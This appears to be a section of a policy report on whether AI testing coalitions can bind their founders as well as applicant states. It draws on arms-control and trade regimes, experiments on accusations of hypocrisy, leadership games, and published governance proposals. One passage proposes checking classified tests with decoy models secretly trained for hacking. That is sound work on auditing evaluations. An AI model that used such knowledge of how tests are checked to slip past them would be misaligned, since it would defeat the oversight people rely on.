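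Like a testing coalition, the missile regime rewards members with access to technology that the founders control, and it relies on the goodwill of a few governments. It differs because counting missiles is easier than judging tests, and because its entry term required states to give something up, whereas a testing condition requires them to examine what they build. The EU case is a poor guide to B, because no AI coalition could offer anything as valuable as EU membership, but it may be a good guide to the years after entry. The WTO's unequal terms were precise, and judges enforced them. No AI body has precise terms or judges to enforce them, so China's acceptance of the WTO terms doesn't show that a candidate would accept a vague testing condition that the founder alone interprets.

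All four cases are famous regimes that survived long enough to have members and scholars, which probably makes double standards look safer than they are. If a founder's hypocrisy had ended a coalition during the first talks, there would be no accession record to study. Suppose founders tried to build 20 coalitions with unequal terms, 12 collapsed early, and the terms held in 6 of the 8 survivors. Counting only the survivors would give unequal terms a 75% success rate, when the true rate was 30%. The record also leaves out states that never applied, whereas Kyiv's objections are on record because it wanted to join.

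The cases aren't independent either. The United States helped found three of the four regimes, and the crucial decisions to join came between 1993 and 2004, when a state that turned down the West had few alternatives. A government that disliked the MTCR's terms in 1998 had no rival group to join for rocket technology, but one that dislikes a testing condition today can join the organisation in Shanghai instead.

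## Experiments: whether an accusation of hypocrisy works

Case histories can't show what an accusation of hypocrisy achieves by itself, because nobody knows what Washington would have done if Ukraine had kept quiet. Researchers can come closer with an experiment, in which they randomly choose who receives the accusation and compare those people with the rest. None of the experiments below is about AI testing, and the participants were mostly members of the public answering surveys or students playing games for small sums.

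### What Americans make of "you do it too"

Whataboutism is answering an accusation with a counter-accusation. In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident who was on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry brought up the Bolivian president's plane, which had to land in Vienna in 2013 while the American government was hunting for Edward Snowden.

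That August and September, researchers surveyed 2,452 American adults online about invented disputes of this kind. Each read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in overcrowded, violent detention centres and planned to deport them into danger. The researchers picked Russia, Turkey or Germany at random as the offender, and in every version the American government criticised it and threatened punishment.

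Each respondent then read one reply from the offender, which was "no comment", a denial, or one of three counter-accusations. Each counter-accusation came with a note that independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. The first was about a similar and recent American act, such as interfering in at least 23 foreign elections since 2000. The second was about a similar act decades ago, such as election interference between 1946 and 1959. The third was about the torture of terrorism suspects, which was unrelated to either story. The table compares each group with the people who read "no comment".

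| Counter-accusation | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar and recent | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated | Down 7 points | No significant change |

A candidate that wanted to embarrass a founder would therefore do best to name a current gap in the founder's own testing. Bringing up surveillance or an old war would probably be less effective.

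The researchers had expected the accusation to do more damage coming from a friendly country, but the accuser's identity made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia was the accuser and by 22 when Germany was. The drop was smaller for Turkey, perhaps because respondents already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The accuser's identity probably matters little because the accusation is about Americans' own country, so they don't have to trust the accuser to be moved by it. If the same is true of AI, a complaint from Beijing about American testing could do as much damage among American voters as one from Ottawa.

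It matters that respondents were told fact-checkers had confirmed the charge. Outsiders can't confirm how much biological testing Washington still does, so its secrecy may protect it from the most damaging kind of complaint.

The largest share of the drop in approval in the survey, nearly 32%, came from people losing the belief that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. Doubt that the United States was the right country to police others accounted for about 12%, and the view that the two countries were morally equivalent for about 5%. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions, so only their order deserves much weight. People seem to have doubted the United States' standing to criticize more than they changed their minds about election interference.

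The respondents were the founder's voters, so the results bear on the founder's threat to refuse a candidate (the q in the earlier inequality). A government with less support at home for punishing others may find it harder to refuse one. But nobody can convert a ten-point fall in support for sanctions into a change in q, and refusing membership usually costs voters less than sanctions do.

### Which replies helped

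In January 2022 the researchers surveyed another 3,200 Americans, and this time some of them also read an American answer to the charge. In one version, a spokesperson dismissed the charge as a distraction. In another, the spokesperson acknowledged a problem and said the government had reviewed its policy or improved conditions. A third defended the American record by saying that American election interference had promoted democracy, or that the country had resettled more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975.

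The original effect appeared again. In the election story, none of the answers made a significant difference. In the refugee story, admitting the fault recovered 11 points of the lost approval, and citing the resettlement record recovered 8. The researchers report no comparable gain from dismissing the charge.

The admission that worked came with a claim that the problem had been fixed, so it gives little evidence about whether a confession alone would work. A founder making the same kind of reply would have to say that it had stopped testing for biological misuse and had now started again. Even that might fail, because the researchers suggest that Americans are more open to their government's explanations on human rights than on national security, and governments usually present tests for hacking and weapons as a security matter. Two stories are too few to establish that difference, though.

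In earlier experiments on argument, one of them with only 140 participants, people generally judged "you do it too" a more reasonable reply than an insult but less reasonable than a direct counterargument. So a candidate that can show a required test is badly designed should probably say that before it mentions the founder's record.

### Whether one state's exit spreads

The American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, are a good parallel to a founder dropping its own testing, because a leading state abandoned a commitment while others watched. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) presents survey experiments by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate in the United States and Argentina. In Argentina, some respondents read that their own country might leave, some that the United States was leaving, and others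 only background on the agreement.

News of the American exit slightly weakened Argentines' climate attitudes but did not meaningfully change their support for the agreement, for international law or for other international institutions. The prospect of their own country leaving lowered support for the agreement in both Argentina and the United States. When the researchers resurveyed some of their American respondents after Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2025, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points. This comparison has no control group, so other events that month may have contributed.

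So the exit did most of its damage at home, among the president's own supporters. A White House that disparaged testing might likewise have little effect on voters abroad but make it harder for a later administration to get a testing law through Congress.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* reports another null result, from 3,000 respondents in China and 3,007 in the United States. They cared a good deal about a climate treaty's design and how much other countries contributed, but learning about other countries' behaviour did not undermine their support for the agreement. Standard accounts of international politics predict that it would.

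By contrast, other survey experiments found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States were more willing to back costly climate policies when other countries were adopting them too, partly because joint action seemed more effective and partly because it seemed fairer. These findings may be compatible with the Paris results, since someone can prefer a shared burden without wanting to abandon a treaty whenever another member falls short of its commitments. A law that makes a candidate's companies submit to tests is more like a costly policy than a treaty already in force. A founder's lapse could therefore reduce public support for a testing bill more than the Paris results alone would suggest.

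Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that when a state doesn't cooperate, voters weigh the harm a harsh response would cause against the risk that leniency will encourage others, and favour compromise when the harm seems greater. If so, people in a country that depends on American models might tolerate an American lapse that they would not forgive in a smaller partner.

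### Games in which one player gives first

Unlike people answering a survey, players in a public goods game lose real money by cooperating. In a typical version, each of four players receives 25 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group as a whole receives 1.6. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore gives nothing. If everyone does that, each player keeps 25 tokens, but if everyone gives everything, each ends up with 40.

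In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) had one player, the leader, contribute first while the others watched. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone decided at once, and they contributed most when the leader could also exclude people. In the published version, Levati and co-authors (2007) report that groups with leaders did much better, but only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when given the choice.

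*The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) compared two of those games with four new ones. A leader with exclusion power could shut one follower out of the next round. The excluded player still received 25 tokens but got nothing from the pot.

| Arrangement | Average contribution out of 25, first 16 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| No leader | 10.04 |
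| Leader gives first and can reward one follower | 14.16 |
| Leader gives first and can exclude one follower | 20.78 |
| Any player may volunteer to give first | 15.70 |
| Same sequence of leaders, but imposed | 8.74 |
| Leader gives last | 10.88 |

Exclusion is the closest equivalent in these games to a coalition refusing to admit a state, and it worked far better than reward. Players also accepted it. Groups later voted twice on whether to keep their leader, and keeping one required all four players to agree. Of the groups whose leader could exclude players, 57% kept the leader at the first vote and 64% at the second. Of those whose leader gave last, only 11% did so at the first vote and 17% at the second.

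Leaders who gave last also barely raised contributions above the level of leaderless groups. A founder that asked candidates to test now and promised to follow later would be in a similar position. The gap between volunteers and imposed leaders is harder to interpret, because a player who volunteers is probably more generous than one the experimenter picks. Followers may have been responding to that generosity rather than to the act of volunteering.

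### When the leader gives little

Followers who see a small first contribution tend to make small ones themselves. In *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Gächter and Renner (2014) studied this with 96 students in groups of four, who played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. Half the groups had a randomly chosen leader who gave first and had no other power. The experimenters also paid followers for accurate guesses about what the other followers would give.

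In the first round, the more the leader gave, the more each follower expected the others to give, and followers' own contributions closely matched their expectations. From the second round on, their expectations depended more on what the other followers had given in the previous round than on what the leader was giving now. Suppose a leader gives 5 tokens in the first round, the followers expect and give 5, and the leader raises the contribution to 15 in the second. By Gächter and Renner's estimates, followers would then expect one another to give only about 8.6 tokens each. If everyone had started at 15, they would expect about 14.7. A founder that repaired its testing after a lapse might similarly find that other states had already adjusted to one another's low standards.

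Leaders did not gain much from setting a good example either. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average, leaders cut back over time, and groups with a leader gave about as much (9.64 tokens) as groups without one (10.24). With only 12 groups on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But in pooled data from 11 such experiments with 369 groups, groups with leaders contributed more, and their members' contributions were closer together. The meta-analysis *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) found that followers give about 79% of what the leader gives and that few players are willing to lead.

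The game closest to a testing double standard would have a leader who gives little and still excludes others for giving little, but none of the games described here imposed that situation. Leaders in Güth and colleagues' exclusion game chose their own contributions and typically gave more than their followers, so the high figure of 20.78 tokens is evidence about strict leaders who also meet their own standard. Rivas and Sutter mention some low contributors who punished high ones, but too few to show how a group reacts.

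The payoffs still suggest that the threat of exclusion should deter followers less when the leader gives nothing, even if no follower cares about fairness. If all four players give 25 tokens, each earns 40, and an excluded follower drops to 25, a loss of 15. If the leader gives nothing while the three followers give 25 each, each follower earns 30 and would lose only 5 by being excluded. In either case, a follower who keeps all 25 tokens for one round gains 15. The loss from exclusion therefore roughly offsets that gain when the leader gives, but is much smaller than the gain when the leader doesn't. In the earlier inequality, B is lower when the leader gives nothing.

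### From students and voters to negotiators

These designs isolate the effect of one piece of information or one rule, which the history of four regimes can't do. They show that both ordinary people and paid student players react to a founder's conduct. But the students earned between 6 and 14 euros on average, and the survey respondents read about invented disputes whose outcomes didn't affect them. A trade minister deciding on a testing law has to think about chip supplies, an alliance and the next election. Negotiators also meet the same counterparts for years, whereas most survey respondents read an accusation once.

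There is a little evidence on professionals. In an experiment on how governments defend themselves when accused of breaking international law, foreign policy specialists recruited through LinkedIn responded much as the American public did. There were also suggestive signs that diplomats from richer and poorer countries reacted differently to governments' rhetoric, which could matter to candidates such as Kenya or Indonesia. But the specialists and diplomats were giving opinions, not deciding whether to sign an agreement.

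The games also leave out the inequality between states. Every player has the same endowment, and a token from the leader is worth as much as anyone else's, whereas in AI, American testing counts for far more than a candidate's. Testing also gives a candidate some protection, while a player always loses money by giving a token.

The experiments agree with the historical record on some points. The small financial centres that won a concession from the OECD in 2001 had pointed out that named members were themselves failing to meet the same rule at the time, and this kind of charge moved American respondents most. Exclusion raised contributions in the laboratory, and the prospect of staying outside the European Union or the WTO helped get candidates to comply. Public sympathy may not be enough for a complaint to succeed, since Ukraine's objection to a discriminatory missile rule did not move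 Washington until Ukraine had something to trade.

The evidence conflicts on whether others follow a bad example. In Gächter and Renner's experiment, students copied a leader who gave little. Yet China accepted WTO terms that the founders never had to meet, and company-formation firms in tax havens checked their customers more carefully than firms in the United States and Britain did. The likeliest explanation is that the students gained nothing personally by giving more than the leader, while China gained membership and the havens stayed off a blacklist. The Network currently attaches no such reward or penalty to testing, so a founder's example could matter more there than in a coalition that controlled access to chips.

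## Institutional proposals: conditions that bind founders too

Several published designs would attach a reward or a penalty to testing or to domestic safety rules, which the Network does not do. Most would formally bind the founders, but they differ widely on who would check that the founders comply.

### Who would examine the founders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. To be certified, a state would have to write the organisation's standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. In the paper's sketch, a company would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the company or a third party would assess the risks. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and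 could stop selling those states advanced chips.

The founders would need certificates like everyone else, but their own regulators would examine their companies, and the organisation would examine only the regulators. This is because international inspectors inside the leading laboratories could learn technical secrets and spread them. A state too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. So American officials would check American companies, while international staff would check some candidates' companies.

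This inequality is milder than the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who ran the nuclear inspectorate and compared its work to a lift company's. He said a notice that the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

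The founders would also have a large say in the standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could set up the organisation and agree on the standards through it. The full report discusses reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips from states that stay outside the coalition. Each member would apply common standards through its own law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would evaluate one another, and the most influential members would use intelligence and diplomacy to correct lapses. That last check works well against a small state, but there is no obvious equivalent for the United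 States. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, concedes that governments may be "tempted to be lenient toward their national champions".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes setting the condition by treaty. Any model above a computing threshold would need audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Whether this binds the founders depends on who acts for the network. If each institute handles its own country's companies, the American centre would need the power to pause an American company, which it lacks today. If the institutes act together, they would all need the kind of access that Britain lost for several weeks in 2026.

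The tightest check on founders comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China through an executive council, with each free to verify the other's compliance. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, so the ban would rule out new models of the kind that a testing condition covers. Having founders check each other could still work in a coalition that requires testing, because rivals have a motive to do so that allies often lack. Smaller members would be far less able to check either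 founder.

According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. These middle powers would be the founders, and American companies would face the same tests as everyone else, whatever the US government did at home.

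### Examining the founders first

The most direct remedy is to reverse the usual order and test founders before applicants. Suppose that three founders agree on a condition in January and six states apply. Assessors spend the first year examining only the three founders, against the same text the applicants will face, and publish the verdicts. A founder that fails gets a deadline to fix the problem, as a candidate would, and has no vote on admissions until it passes. Candidates also see what counts as a pass before they spend anything.

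A powerful founder may refuse to be assessed. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and might well see a foreign assessment as part of that. But the United States submits to the FATF's evaluations, and a failing grade in one helped produce a new law, though not a lasting one. A refusal would also give candidates useful information while they could still decline to join. The other founders could then begin without the founder that refused, or stop claiming that the condition applies to all.

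The harder objection is that founders who must pass first have a strong incentive to set an easy test. American negotiators, for example, could propose voluntary cyber tests against a classified benchmark that the United States would already pass when it signed. This would avoid a double standard but involve little testing. Requiring founders to pass first therefore works only if someone other than the founders helps write the standard.

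### An outside standard-setter

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the Network's institutes with the UN Scientific Panel on AI to define what evaluators measure and how. The panel's 40 members come from many regions. Her model is civil aviation, where governments created a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules.

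If a coalition adopted such a body's list of risks and methods, a founder that wanted to drop biological tests would have to persuade the body or openly depart from the list. The panel is far from this role. Its first publication, in July 2026, was a general assessment of AI and its implications, which is much easier to agree on than a test.

Outsiders would know less than the founders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the American government is well placed to shape global rules because it has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. Trager and colleagues add that even a computing threshold requires inside knowledge. If a new algorithm lets developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a threshold of 10^25 operations will miss a model trained with 10^24. But a body that learned about such algorithms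 could also leak them.

They offer a partial reply from the nuclear inspectorate, which began to use national intelligence after the discovery of secret sites in Iraq. It limited the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and took private briefings through its director general. A founder could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though they expect that to persuade fewer states. The coalition could add its own rule that a founder may propose extra tests in this way but may not remove any.

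### Terms that survive a change of name

The American testing body has had three names since 2024, and a condition requiring "an AI safety institute in the Network" would have caused an argument unrelated to testing each time the name changed. It would also have admitted a state whose institute never examined a frontier model, while excluding one that sent every model to a competent laboratory abroad.

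A term written by function requires someone independent of the developer to examine the model for specified risks, with specified access and for a specified time. A founder can then rename or merge its institute, but it no longer meets the condition if the work stops. The Federation of American Scientists applies the same approach to a different problem, proposing that NIST publish function-based criteria for the "trusted partners" who get American models early. Trager and colleagues would likewise judge a state's regulators by outcomes, as the FATF does.

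Vague words such as "adequate" or "severe" can make these conditions ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed American framework for using "severe risk" throughout without defining it. It also noted that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident. Conditions can avoid this problem by naming things an assessor can observe, such as days of access.

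A testing condition should also have a modest function. It can reasonably require a member to look for certain abilities, but not to prove that a model is harmless. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer hard biology questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

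### Peer review and classified tests

The FATF offers an existing model for peer review. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity (2026), an evaluation takes more than a year, applies the same standards to every jurisdiction and ends in a public report. AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* gives the current timetable, with a review every six years and three years to fix the main faults before a country can be publicly listed. That would be too slow for AI, since Washington changed its regime several times between January 2025 and September 2026. A coalition would need to review members every year or whenever one of them changed its rules.

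Secrecy is the most serious obstacle. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence and national security out of its survey because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents, "whose absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Peers who asked about the NSA's benchmark would face the same problem.

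Reviewers who cannot see a member's classified tests could still check whether they work. They might prepare ten versions of a model, secretly train four of them to be good at hacking, and ask the testers which ones they would flag. If the testers picked the right four, the reviewers would know that the tests worked. If they picked only two of the four, the tests would be missing half of what they were meant to find. Few members have the skill to make convincing decoys, and the exercise would not show that the testers examined every real model. To check that, reviewers would need a confidential log of models and dates from the member, which they could compare with public launches.

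A founder might refuse this as well. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors, which names centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would be easier for Washington to accept and would separate writing the benchmark from applying it. But the assessors would be American, so a candidate might think the United States was inspecting itself. The coalition could resolve this by giving no credit for tests that reviewers cannot check in any way. A founder could still keep its secrets, but it would get a lower score.

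### Suspending a founder

Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) describes how the FATF treats a state with serious faults. The state spends a year under observation, agrees an action plan, makes a high-level political commitment and goes on the "grey list". It comes off the list after a successful visit, if the members agree by consensus. The FATF has never put the United States on that list, so a written procedure is not enough to bind a founder.

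The default matters because, in a coalition of ten that needs unanimity to suspend a member, one friendly government can protect a founder. If suspension begins automatically when the founder misses its repair date, the founder stays suspended unless the coalition decides otherwise. Trager and colleagues apply the same logic to trade. They propose that states write trade restrictions into domestic law as a condition of certification, so that governments have to spend political effort to avoid enforcing them. To stop a hostile member from dragging out a suspension, the coalition could lift it as soon as the founder passes a new examination.

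If the coalition suspended the United States, it could lose its best models and chips. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of one key market might set off a chain of exits. The coalition should therefore start by withdrawing privileges that other members can do without, such as the founder's vote on admissions, its turn in the chair and its access to other members' test results. O'Keefe's account of the chip industry suggests that allies also have some leverage, since Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced AI chips and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Using that leverage against Washington would be extremely risky for Taiwan in particular, so a candidate should not count on it.

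### A coalition without the United States

If the United States rejects every remedy, the others could go ahead alone. An adviser at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 doubted this would achieve much. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the adviser as saying that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips to back up the demand. Another participant said that people at the leading American companies wanted middle powers to act, because they did not consider their own government reliable.

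LaForge and Orr reply that companies want customers. That incentive has worked up to a point in the EU, whose code of practice OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. But a company cannot obey two governments that give opposite orders. A coalition of buyers could insist on testing any model that American companies sell to its members, but it could do nothing about a model that the US government keeps in the country, as the British found with Mythos 5.1. Its tests would cover most of the models its citizens use but miss some of the most dangerous ones.

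### A sample condition

The six features of a testing regime can be written as a short text. Each member ensures that a tester the developer neither owns nor controls examines each frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. The tester may be public or private, domestic or foreign.

1. **Risks covered.** The tests cover cyber capability, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control.
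2. **Models and developers covered.** They apply to every frontier model from every developer based in the member's territory.
3. **Timing.** Testers have the model for at least 30 days before its first outside use, and no member asks a developer to keep a model from another member's testers.
4. **Obligation.** A law compels the developer to submit the model.
5. **Consequences of a bad result.** A public authority can hold back the release if the model crosses a published limit or the tests are unfinished. It gives reasons and reviews the decision every 30 days.
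6. **Openness.** The member publishes its criteria and a summary of each result, and lets cleared reviewers from other members check the secret parts.

Two of these lines answer faults in existing proposals. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would have made testing compulsory, but the testers could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have launched if they missed their deadline. A government could have made that scheme ineffective by underfunding the testers. To avoid the opposite danger, an indefinite veto, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that any decision to block a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible. The Paris Call has neither a gate nor a veto, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth.

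The table applies the sample to the three most likely founders in December 2026.

| Line | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks covered | Fail: cyber only under the June order, loss of control not on the centre's list | Pass | Pass |
| Models and developers covered | Fail: agreements with five developers, not including Meta | Pass, narrowly: Google DeepMind is the only leading developer based there | Pass |
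| Timing | Fail: no minimum, and asked companies to withhold models from Britain | Fail: no guaranteed minimum | Fail: report due by launch |
| Obligation | Fail: voluntary | Fail: voluntary | Fail, narrowly: companies must test, but the law does not require an independent tester |
| Consequences of a bad result | Fail: has held models back, but under no published rule | Fail: the developer decides | Fail, narrowly: can withdraw a model, but does not hold one back for unfinished tests |
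| Openness | Fail: classified benchmark, unpublished framework | Fail: no published limits | Fail: reports mostly confidential |

None of the three would be admitted. The EU did better against the earlier hypothetical term, which accepted companies' own tests. The difference, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), is that the AI Act does not explicitly require audits of companies' evaluation procedures, while the code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. If that part of the code were compulsory, the EU would pass on the fourth line.

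Britain fails four lines because it has no statute, but it already has the testers to carry one out, so Parliament could fix most of its score with one act. The United States also has testers, but it would need a law, a wider list of risks, published criteria and a promise not to interfere with its allies' access. If these three wrote the sample condition and then applied it to Brazil or Kenya, they would be requiring something none of them does. Examining the founders first would show this before any candidate had paid for a test, and the founders could then change either their own regimes or the text.

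### Which remedies change a candidate's decision

In the earlier inequality, a candidate complies when (p − q)B > C. Peer review affects this condition most directly by making it harder for an untested state to get in, which lowers q. In the weak-threat case, the left side was 2 and C was 3. If reviews lowered q from 0.7 to 0.5, the left side would rise to 4, and the candidate would comply even if the review added 0.5 to its costs.

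Terms that define requirements by function mainly lower C, because a candidate can use a regional hub or a foreign laboratory instead of building an institute. An outside standard-setter protects p, since a founder cannot change the requirements after the candidate has met them. It also makes private exceptions like those for Ukraine and South Korea harder to grant, if founders cannot waive the standard.

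Examining the founders before the candidate answers the complaint about standing, but does not by itself change any of the four quantities. The calculation changes only if the founders respond by testing more, which would lower C and raise B, the opposite of what a lapse does. If they publish a failing grade and carry on as before, the candidate has better grounds for its complaint but faces the same decision.

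Suspending a founder's vote is also mostly a moral remedy at the time of entry, though it may lower q slightly by stopping a lapsed founder from approving a friend without proper scrutiny. Its practical value comes after entry, when members need to believe that the coalition will act against any of them, founders included.

None of the five remedies adds as much to B as the trade restrictions in Trager and colleagues' plan or the chip controls in O'Keefe's. A candidate that depends on imported chips might accept either scheme without any remedies. A state with other suppliers would have more reason to insist on them.
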